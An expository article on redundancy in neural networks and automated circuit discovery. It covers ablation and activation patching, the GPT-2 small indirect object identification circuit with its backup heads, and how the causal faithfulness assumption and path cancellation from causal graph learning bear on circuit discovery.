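# Redundancy in neural networks and the assumptions behind automated circuit discovery

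## Circuits, ablation and two meanings of faithfulness

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's outputs in terms of its internal computations. A network has too many parts for anyone to read through, so the methods disturb parts and measure how the output changes. Most of them test each part separately and keep it in the explanation only if disturbing it changes the output by enough. Researchers call the remaining parts, usually a small fraction of the network, a circuit.

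That test can go wrong, and the best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, nicknamed "name movers", do most of the copying of that name to the output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, removed all three at once and were surprised to find that the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three heads, the preference changed by 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57. Other heads had taken over the copying. Judged only by the size of the drop, the name movers would seem hardly to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret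 activation patching* that removing a single head causes the same problem, because a backup head makes up for the loss of a name mover and makes it look less important than it is.

So the one-at-a-time test works only if disturbing any important component on its own has an effect. The central questions about redundancy in circuit discovery are how far trained networks meet that condition and how useful a circuit is when they don't.

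### A transformer as a graph of components

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave what has become the usual description of the next steps in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. The components are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives some positions more weight than others ("attends" to them) and copies over a mixture of what the stream holds there. An MLP layer transforms the information already present at each position separately. After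 the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function converts the logits into probabilities.

Leaving aside a normalisation step, the final stream is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( \sum_{r} a_{\ell,r} + m_\ell \Big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_{\ell,r}$ is the output of head $r$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Since every output is a separate term, it is easy to remove one component. But every later component then reads a stream without that term, so its output may change too. The change that a researcher measures at the end therefore combines the loss of the term with any changes in later outputs.

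This description turns the network into a graph. The nodes are heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one node to another if the second takes the first's output as input. Because the stream adds up all earlier outputs, each node has an edge to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes and edges are together supposed to produce the behaviour. Researchers can also draw the graph more finely, with single neurons as nodes, or with a separate node for each head at each token position.

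### Ablation, patching and what they measure

Ablating a component means overwriting its output with another value while the rest of the network runs as usual. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant, and zeroing removes that too. Hanna and colleagues relay a related warning that zeros can push a network outside its normal range of internal values, so that it breaks even when the ablated component was unimportant.

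Mean ablation replaces a component's value with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts and keeps what they share, so the effect depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to find the answer. Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value on some other prompt.

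Ablation methods disturb a component to different degrees. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place them on a single scale, using pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers. On this scale, +1 is the component's normal value, 0 is the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, and −1 is its value on the opposite prompt. Swapping in the value from the opposite prompt therefore reverses the signal rather than just deleting it. The positions of zero and mean ablation on the scale vary from prompt to prompt. Two researchers who both report ablating the same head may therefore have altered it quite differently, and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that the choice of ablation can change which circuit is found for the same model and task.

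Activation patching is ablation with a value from a deliberately chosen contrasting prompt. It takes three runs. The first processes a clean prompt, the second a corrupted version of it, and the third repeats one of the two with a stored value from the other written into the component under test. If $M$ is some measure of the output, the effect of components $S$ on a prompt $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

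where $f$ is the network and $\tilde h_S$ the replacement value. Patching can only detect components that behave differently on the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that track the person. It passes over any component that registers that the answer should be a country, since such a component does the same thing in both runs.

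The patch can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run, and the component was necessary if the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run, and the component was sufficient if the behaviour comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two tests can find different components. Suppose component C gives the right output if either A or B supplies the right signal. Noising A or B alone doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies the signal, so a search by noising finds only C. A search by denoising finds all three. If C instead needs both A and B, noising finds all three and denoising finds only C.

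Denoising is better suited than noising to parallel heads that do the same job, since they resemble the either-or case. But a real network can contain both arrangements, so switching to denoising would only change which components researchers miss. Denoising can also overlook earlier components, because the clean value of a late component already carries their results, and restoring it alone can bring back the behaviour. In practice, most automated searches rely on noising, or on an estimate of its effect, one connection at a time.

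The usual output measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one (here, "Mary" minus "John"). GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on sentences like the example, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Apart from normalisation, logits are linear in the residual stream, so each component's output raises or lowers the difference by a definite amount. Equal increases to both names' logits cancel. An accuracy score would miss a component that shifts the model's confidence without changing its top answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can also detect components that make the right answer less likely. In denoising experiments, however, the measure can make damage look like partial recovery, because a corrupted run tends to favour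 the wrong name and a patch that merely damages the model will lower that name's score.

### The indirect object identification task

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each sentence names two people, repeats one of the names as the subject of the main clause, and stops where the other name should come. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, remove any that has occurred twice, and output the one that is left.

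Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output, looking first for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those heads, and so on. To do this, they introduced path patching, which limits a patch to chosen connections and so separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

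| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write down its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers' attention away from the subject (the "S"), "John" |
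| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Normally contribute little to the answer; take over once the name movers are gone |

The evidence for these labels is uneven, but it is strong for the name movers. Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, they list checks they didn't have time to run.

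The circuit also contains no MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running when they evaluated it. When they ablated these layers one at a time, only the first seemed to matter much. When they ablated the other eleven together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so on average the model preferred the wrong name.

The study dates from 2022 and used a model that was small even then, but it remains the main reference case. Gong and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues both tested their 2026 methods on it, and the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used software library TransformerLens, takes newcomers through the same analysis. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing the task: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with. The circuit is familiar enough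 that GPT-5 can describe its main head groups in an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), although it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic rather than Redwood Research, where the lead authors worked. Because the circuit is so well known, an AI system that "rediscovers" it may only be remembering it. Bayat Makou and colleagues also object to the phrase "the IOI circuit" because it suggests that there is only one.

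### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident, so they wanted a more systematic check that nothing else was missing. They proposed three criteria. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, which they run by ablating everything outside it, and $F$ the average logit difference.

A circuit is faithful if the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46 and the model's score was 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score. Later studies often rescale the measure to compare tasks. Hanna and colleagues use $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's score, $b$ is the model's score on clean prompts and $b'$ is its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means that the circuit's score matches the full model's.

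A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that run side by side, where success in either is enough for the right output. Each is perfectly faithful on its own. Their second criterion, completeness, catches the omission by requiring the circuit and the model to stay alike under further damage: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

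$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Take $C_1$ as the proposed circuit and let $K$ be all of it. Nothing remains of the circuit, so it fails, while the model still has $C_2$ and succeeds.

A circuit with 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which built up $K$ one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, most of the original logit difference. The published circuit is therefore incomplete by their own criterion. The subsets with large gaps mixed heads from several groups in ways they could not interpret. They also tried a cruder circuit of 13 heads, without any backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full 26-head circuit, so measuring faithfulness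 did not reveal that heads were missing.

Minimality guards against the opposite fault, padding. For each component $v$ in the circuit there must be some set $K$ of other circuit components such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because of redundancy. If $C$ contains both twin circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing any part of $C_1$ has no effect unless $C_2$ is removed first. All 26 heads passed the test, though the threshold was as low as 1% of the original logit difference.

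Usage has since changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. The survey defines "completeness" as the share of the behaviour that the identified components account for, which is close to what Wang and colleagues meant by faithfulness. The 2022 definition of completeness is more useful for redundant networks because it requires agreement after further ablations.

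### Circuit faithfulness and causal faithfulness

A worse ambiguity comes from causal graph learning, where "faithfulness" means something else. Researchers in that field use patterns in data to infer which variables influence which. They commonly assume causal faithfulness, which means that causally linked variables also show a statistical dependence. If one variable raises another along one route and lowers it by the same amount along a second, the two can look unrelated, and a method that relies on the assumption will draw no link between them.

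Circuit faithfulness measures how closely a finished circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Causal faithfulness is a condition on the system under study, which researchers assume before the search starts. Because circuit discovery can intervene on the network as well as observe it, it needs only a related condition, that a component which matters shows an effect when it is disturbed alone. A good circuit faithfulness score does not show that this condition held. For example, the 13-head IOI circuit comes within 0.1 of the full model but omits all eight heads that keep the model working when the name movers fail.

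## The faithfulness assumption in causal graph learning

Researchers use causal graph learning when they have recorded data but cannot run experiments, as often happens in medicine and economics. Many of its methods assume causal faithfulness, which lets them treat statistical independence as a sign that two variables have no direct causal link. Circuit discovery similarly treats a small ablation effect as a sign that a component does not matter. Researchers have argued about failures of faithfulness since the 1990s.

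### From data to a graph

Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, illustrate the task with an old example about birth control pills and thrombosis, the formation of a blood clot. The pill adds a clotting chemical to the blood, which makes thrombosis more likely. It also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy makes thrombosis more likely too. Thrombosis causes chest pain. These claims form a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, in which each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. A cause is direct if changing it can still change the effect when an experimenter holds all the other recorded variables fixed, so whether a cause counts as direct depends on which other variables the researcher has recorded.

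The causal Markov condition connects such a graph to data by stating that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given the values of its direct causes. For instance, once a doctor knows whether a woman has had thrombosis, learning whether she takes the pill gives no further information about her chest pain. The condition is plausible only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables.

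A graphical rule called d-separation finds all the independences that follow from the Markov condition. It treats statistical dependence as travelling along paths in the graph, with or against the arrows. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), the path is open until the researcher conditions on B, which means comparing only cases with the same value of B. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), B is called a collider, and the path is closed until the researcher conditions on B or one of its effects. For example, among women with the same pill use, the clotting chemical and pregnancy are independent. Among those who had thrombosis, the two become dependent, because the absence of one cause makes the other more likely. A set of variables d-separates two others if conditioning on it leaves every path between them closed.

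The best-known algorithm that works backwards from independences to a graph is called PC. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, a paper first presented in 2006, give its steps:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test each joined pair for independence, first without conditioning on anything, then conditioning on one neighbouring variable, then on two, and so on. If a test finds independence, delete the edge and record the conditioning set as the pair's separating set.
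3. Look at every triple X – Y – Z in which X and Z are not joined. If Y is absent from the separating set of X and Z, make Y a collider: X → Y ← Z.
4. Direct any further edges whose orientation follows from the arrows already in place.

Some edges may stay undirected because different graphs can imply exactly the same independences, as the chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z do.

The Markov condition guarantees that step 2 will find a separating set for every pair without an arrow, but not that every pair with a separating set lacks an arrow. A graph with an arrow between every pair implies no independences, so it satisfies the Markov condition whatever the data. Causal faithfulness is the further assumption that the only independences in the data are those that the Markov condition implies. Under both assumptions, two variables are independent given a set exactly when that set d-separates them,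 so PC can safely delete the edge between any pair for which it finds a separating set.

### A cancellation among three variables

The smallest graph in which two routes can cancel has three variables. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, describe it with linear equations:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = a_{12}X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_3 = a_{13}X_1 + a_{23}X_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

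The $\varepsilon$ terms are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Suppose that $X_1$ affects $X_2$ with strength 0.5, $X_2$ affects $X_3$ with strength 0.8, and $X_1$ affects $X_3$ directly with strength −0.4. The covariance of $X_1$ and $X_3$ adds up both routes:

$$\mathrm{cov}(X_1, X_3) = a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23} = -0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0$$

All three arrows are real and none is weak, but $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent. Even with unlimited data and error-free tests, PC goes wrong:

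1. It starts with the edges $X_1$–$X_2$, $X_2$–$X_3$ and $X_1$–$X_3$.
2. Without conditioning, the correlation is 0.45 between $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0.56 between $X_2$ and $X_3$, so those edges stay. The correlation between $X_1$ and $X_3$ is zero. PC deletes that edge and records an empty separating set.
3. Next come the tests that condition on one variable. They use partial correlation, which is the correlation left after subtracting what the conditioning variable explains. It is 0.54 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ given $X_3$, and 0.62 for $X_2$ and $X_3$ given $X_1$, so both edges stay. For $X_1$ and $X_3$ given $X_2$ it is −0.34, but PC never runs this test because it has already deleted the edge.
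4. The triple $X_1$ – $X_2$ – $X_3$ remains, and $X_2$ is not in the empty separating set. PC therefore makes it a collider.

The output is $X_1 \to X_2 \leftarrow X_3$. It omits one real edge and reverses the arrow between $X_2$ and $X_3$. Anyone who relied on this graph would expect changing $X_2$ to have no effect on $X_3$, but each unit added to $X_2$ raises $X_3$ by 0.8.

The skipped test would not have exposed the mistake, because a collider at $X_2$ also makes $X_1$ and $X_3$ dependent given $X_2$. The wrong graph reproduces every variance and covariance of the true system if $X_3$ has variance 1.64 and no causes, and $X_2$ is 0.5 times $X_1$ plus about 0.49 times $X_3$ plus noise of variance 0.61.

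Uhler and colleagues point out that the difficulty disappears if the researcher already knows the causal order. The researcher then only needs to check whether each edge's own strength is zero. For the missing edge, testing whether $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent given $X_2$ does this.

### Exact violations and near violations

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is very unlikely. If the direct effect were −0.41 instead of −0.4, $X_1$ and $X_3$ would be dependent. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines formalised this intuition as a theorem about linear Gaussian models in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Meek (2013) proved the same for discrete variables in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, which dates from 1995.

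An independence that the graph does not imply can hold only if the parameters satisfy a particular polynomial equation, such as $a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23} = 0$. The solutions of each equation form a surface in parameter space, and a surface has no volume. A graph has finitely many of these equations, so all their surfaces together still have no volume (they have "measure zero"). If the parameters are drawn from any smooth probability distribution, the chance of an exact violation of faithfulness is therefore zero.

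Meek also noted that this result is limited because the interesting problems in learning from a sample concern near violations of faithfulness. Suppose the direct effect in the example is −0.38. The correlation between $X_1$ and $X_3$ is then about 0.016, while the sampling error of a correlation estimated from 1,000 cases is about 0.03. The test will usually fail to distinguish the correlation from zero, so PC will make the same two mistakes as before.

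More data would eventually solve this case, but nobody can say in advance how much is enough. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, cite a proof of this by Robins and colleagues. Under the standard faithfulness assumption, algorithms such as PC converge on the right answer for each system, but no sample size keeps the risk of error low for all systems at once, because a faithful system can be arbitrarily close to an unfaithful one.

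Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, a paper from 2003, restored the guarantee with a stronger assumption. A system is $\lambda$-strong-faithful if every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger in size than some fixed $\lambda$:

$$|\mathrm{corr}(X_i, X_j \mid X_S)| > \lambda \quad \text{whenever } S \text{ does not d-separate } X_i \text{ and } X_j$$

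For a fixed number of variables, the $\lambda$ that PC needs shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, to around 0.01 for 10,000 cases. But the systems that violate this condition no longer have measure zero, because each surface of exact violations thickens into a slab. Uhler and colleagues studied how much of the parameter space these slabs fill.

They let every arrow's strength range uniformly from −1 to 1 and derived lower bounds on the share of violations for three shapes of graph with $p$ variables. A tree has a single route between any two variables. A cycle is a ring of edges, ignoring their direction, like the triangle in the example. The last shape, a bipartite graph, has one source variable that affects $p-2$ intermediate variables in parallel, all of which affect one target. The percentages are these bounds for $p=10$.

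| Shape | Lower bound on violations | $\lambda = 0.001$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | $1-(1-\lambda)^{p-1}$ | 0.9% | 8.6% | 61% |
| Single cycle | $1-(1-\lambda)^{p+\binom{p-1}{2}}$ | 4.5% | 37% | 99% |
| Parallel routes | $1-(1-\lambda)^{(p-2)(2^{p-3}+1)}$ | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For parallel routes, the exponent roughly doubles with each added variable, so strong faithfulness can hold only if the number of variables grows more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size.

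Uhler and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random graphs for each setting. With ten variables and an average of only two neighbours each, about 70% of the systems violated strong faithfulness at $\lambda = 0.001$, about 90% at 0.01 and nearly all at 0.1. The share rose with the number of variables and the density of edges.

Some of these violations come from weak arrows rather than cancellation. In a tree, only one route connects any two variables, so a near violation means that some arrow on it is weak, and missing a weak arrow may do little harm. To separate the two causes, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations without weak arrows, setting the minimum strength at 0.25, 0.5 and then 0.75. This removed a large share of the violations in trees and a smaller share in cycles. It made hardly any difference for parallel routes, because strong effects can cancel as well as weak ones. It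 did not help with dense random graphs either. Of the three shapes, parallel routes are the most similar to a network with duplicate components, so the result for them is the study's most worrying one for circuit discovery.

The percentages show that the guarantee behind PC seldom applies at realistic sample sizes, not that PC gets most edges wrong. A system counts as a violation if even one partial correlation falls below $\lambda$ by accident, and ten variables have 11,520 partial correlations (45 pairs with 256 possible conditioning sets each). The percentages also depend on the uniform distribution of strengths. Uhler and colleagues note that there would be fewer violations if strengths clustered near −1 and 1, and more if they clustered near zero.

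There is some evidence that violations of faithfulness also cause problems in practice. *An empirical study of one of the simplest causal prediction algorithms* tested a method that predicts the effect of an intervention from a pattern of four independences among four variables. The method worked well when few variables influenced the system. When there were many and some were unrecorded, its predictions could be worse than those of crude baselines, which the study attributes to violations of strong faithfulness.

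### Cancellation by design

The measure-zero argument also assumes that causal strengths arise like random draws. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, draws an analogy to rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers but come up all the time because people don't pick numbers at random from the number line. Living things are not random draws either, and many survive because their internal processes cancel outside disturbances.

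Andersen's example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides. Salinity affects the ion balance in their muscle cells by several routes, but two ion pumps together keep the balance steady. Within the range the slugs normally encounter, salinity and ion balance are statistically independent even though salinity affects ion balance. Slugs with badly matched pumps died early, so evolution pushed the strengths of these effects towards values that cancel. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, extend the point to engineered systems and give a genetic example in which one gene affects another both directly and through a third that compensates. They consider path cancellation unlikely in a randomly generated model but very likely in practice.

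Even an inexact balance can mislead researchers. Andersen observes that a mismatch smaller than the measurement error looks the same as an exact balance. Infrequent measurement can also hide a mismatch. If a system recovers from a disturbance within 50 milliseconds and the instrument takes a reading every 500, the readings will miss the recovery. A researcher could detect the mismatch with the right experiment, but would need to know the graph to choose that experiment.

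One reply is that aiming at cancellation does not ensure it. *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* (Weinberger, 2017) discusses an example by Steel in which a city improves its roads, expects faster driving to cause more deaths, and hires just enough police to offset the increase. Steel argues that the city's intention is not enough by itself. The effects are sure to cancel if the city can also control their strengths and no random influences disturb them. Either condition may fail in practice, which weakens the objection for city policy. The reply is weaker for sea slugs, because natural selection can adjust the strengths of the effects and removes many of the animals in which random influences disturb the balance.

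Weinberger's own, more ambitious reply is that if two strengths match for a reason, something outside the three-variable graph must have coordinated them. In the city, it is the decision about hiring police, which depends on how dangerous the roads are. In an animal, it is survival, because biologists study only the animals that lived, and those are the ones in which the effects balance. Standard rules of causal modelling require researchers to include a common cause like the city's decision and to avoid selecting their sample by an outcome like survival. If they do, the data also cover cases in which the effects do not cancel, such as cities that hired nobody, and faithfulness holds in the larger model.

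The argument holds, but it only helps researchers who can observe those other cases. Weinberger accepts that faithfulness still fails in the original population. For a trained neural network, the outside influence would be the training process, and someone who examines one finished network sees only one outcome of that process. If training favoured cancelling pathways, data from that network would not reveal it. How much cancellation language models contain has to be measured.

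Weinberger treats cancellation by pure coincidence separately. Coincidences can be probable. For example, two coins that each land heads 90% of the time will usually both land heads, without any coordination. Weinberger therefore defends faithfulness here on the grounds that a faithful graph predicts an independence from its structure alone, whereas an unfaithful graph needs specially chosen causal strengths to fit it. This defence does not rely on violations being rare. *Causal Razors (2023)* distinguishes between holding such an assumption as a claim about the true causal system and holding it as a rule of method. Weinberger's argument supports the rule of method, because it gives a reason to try the simpler graph first but no evidence that a deleted arrow is absent from the true system.

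### Weaker assumptions and detectable violations

PC needs only two parts of faithfulness, which Ramsey and colleagues isolate. Under adjacency-faithfulness, two variables joined by an arrow are dependent whatever the researcher conditions on, which justifies deleting edges. Orientation-faithfulness, which PC uses to decide which way arrows point, concerns triples X – Y – Z in which no arrow joins X and Z. If Y is a collider, X and Z must be dependent given any set that contains Y; otherwise, they must be dependent given any set that leaves Y out.

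The distinction matters because a failure of orientation-faithfulness can be detected from data if adjacency-faithfulness holds. Zhang and Spirtes give an example in which a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and the hand he uses affects whether the bomb explodes, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion. Bite and explosion are therefore independent both with and without conditioning on the hand. PC stops at the first separating set, which is empty, and wrongly makes the hand a collider. If it also checked the set containing the hand, it would find that both sets separate bite and explosion, which is impossible in a graph that satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness.

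Ramsey and colleagues built this check into a revised algorithm, Conservative PC, which leaves the direction of such a triple open. They proved that its output is correct if the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness hold. In their simulations, it was almost as fast as PC and drew significantly fewer false arrowheads, even when the data came from a faithful system. However, adjacency-faithfulness is still a strong assumption. When Uhler and colleagues counted only violations of adjacency-faithfulness, the share in random ten-variable graphs fell slightly, and their lower bound for parallel routes stayed the same.

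Conservative PC also fails on the three-variable example. The only separating set for $X_1$ and $X_3$ is the empty one, so the extra check detects no conflict and the algorithm makes $X_2$ a collider, as PC does. Zhang and Spirtes call a violation undetectable if the data are faithful to some other, wrong graph, and they illustrate the same case with the pill, pregnancy and thrombosis. Recording one more variable can make the violation detectable. If the direct effect of −0.4 ran through a fourth, recorded variable, $X_1$ and $X_3$ would be independent both without conditioning and given the two intermediate variables, and Conservative PC would flag the conflict.

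Some failures of adjacency-faithfulness can be detected without an extra variable. In another example from Zhang and Spirtes, a bell rings with probability 0.2 if two fair coins match and 0.8 if they differ. Each coin on its own is independent of the bell, so PC deletes both arrows. But each coin is informative about the bell once the other is known. No graph is faithful to this pattern, so the failure is detectable. It arises because the bell depends on the coins jointly, not because pathways cancel.

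The violations that remain undetectable always involve cancellation between several causal connections. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery (2016)* reports a further result by Zhang and Spirtes that narrows the problem to triangles, which are sets of three variables all joined to one another. If no violation occurs within a triangle (triangle-faithfulness) and the true graph has no superfluous arrows, every other violation is detectable from data. Triangle-faithfulness is strictly weaker than adjacency-faithfulness. Spirtes and Zhang later strengthened it to give guarantees at finite sample sizes as well, but with more answers of "undecidable".

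A transformer's graph is full of triangles because each component has an edge to every later one. In the three-variable example, knowing the order of the variables was enough to find the missing edge, but only because the noise terms made $X_2$ vary partly on its own. The order of a transformer's layers is also known, but its internal computation is normally deterministic, meaning that the earlier outputs determine the next one. Weinberger lists deterministic systems as another case in which faithfulness fails. If we removed the noise in $X_2$ and $X_3$ from the example, $X_2$ would always equal half of $X_1$, $X_3$ would always be zero, and no statistical test could recover the arrows. However, a researcher can overwrite a component's output directly, and Mazaheri and colleagues show that such interventions can identify a graph under a weaker assumption that allows for cancellation.

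## What the assumption becomes when the network can be intervened on

A good objection to applying these results to neural networks is that someone who studies a transformer, unlike a doctor or an economist with only recorded data, already knows its wiring and the order in which it computes, and can set any part of it to any value. Researchers also don't have to worry about hidden common causes, because the prompt is the only outside influence and they choose it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, accordingly treat a language model's computation graph as its causal graph. The prompt supplies the outside conditions, fixed functions determine every later value, and overwriting a value is an intervention in the textbook sense.

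Uhler and colleagues accept that knowing the variables' order removes the problem in their three-variable case. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025), a study of causal discovery with neural networks, cites work suggesting that interventional data could replace the faithfulness assumption, but leaves testing this to later research.

The objection is right about the wiring, since all the edges of GPT-2 small exist whatever the prompt. But researchers don't know which of those edges matter for a given behaviour, and they use circuit discovery to find out by changing one part and watching the output. They still have to assume that if a part matters, changing it alone will change the output.

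A component matters for a behaviour if changing it changes the output at some setting of the other components. This definition is by analogy with *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2001 paper (Pearl, 2013), in which one variable has a controlled direct effect on another if changing the first changes the second at some setting of the remaining variables. If "matters" meant "has an effect when changed alone", the assumption would be empty. Ablating one component tests only the setting that the prompt produces, and it lets later components respond to the change. An important component can therefore appear to have no effect because a parallel one already supplies the same signal, or because its effects along different routes cancel.

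### Intervention faithfulness

Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2024), in *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions*, state the corresponding assumption for causal graphs in general. Suppose that a researcher cuts variable $X_i$ off from its usual causes and sets it at random from outside. Let $D$ measure how far the distribution of another variable $X_j$ then moves. The system satisfies intervention faithfulness at threshold $\varepsilon$ if, for every such pair,

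$$D\big(P(X_j),\; P(X_j \mid do(X_i))\big) > \varepsilon \iff \text{a directed path leads from } X_i \text{ to } X_j$$

Every intervention must therefore detectably change everything downstream of it, and nothing else. A one-at-a-time ablation search makes nearly the same assumption when it discards components whose effect is below $\varepsilon$.

Cancellation breaks this assumption too. In the three-variable example, changing $X_1$ doesn't change $X_3$, however large the intervention or the sample. Chevalley and colleagues prove that linear systems with randomly drawn strengths satisfy the assumption with probability one when $\varepsilon = 0$. This is the same measure-zero argument as before, and it has the same weaknesses.

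They also analyse a weaker version, which requires only that intervening on a variable affect its direct effects. The influence on more distant variables may fade or cancel out. But $X_3$ is a direct effect of $X_1$, so the weaker version doesn't cover the example.

Even where the assumption holds, their method recovers only a causal order, a ranking of the variables in which causes come before effects. Intervening on every variable guarantees a valid ranking. The ranking is useful for genes, whose order nobody knows in advance, but in a transformer the layers already fix the order.

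Single interventions can reveal more if the system is linear. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, explains that the effects along different routes then add up, so a researcher can find a hidden arrow by subtraction. In the example, one experiment shows that $X_1$ moves $X_2$ by 0.5, and another that $X_2$ moves $X_3$ by 0.8, so the route through $X_2$ should carry 0.4. Since the total effect of $X_1$ on $X_3$ is zero, the direct arrow must contribute −0.4. This works even without faithfulness, but it is not reliable for attention heads and MLP layers because they are nonlinear.

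### Intervention-immediacy faithfulness

Mazaheri and colleagues avoid the need for linearity by holding other variables fixed. They call B a *most immediate child* of A if the arrow A → B is the only directed path from A to B, so no other path can cancel A's effect on B. In the three-variable example, $X_2$ is a most immediate child of $X_1$, but $X_3$ is not, because a second path reaches it through $X_2$.

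Every variable with direct effects has at least one most immediate child, which is the direct effect that comes first in the causal order. A second path to that child would have to pass through an earlier direct effect, and there is none.

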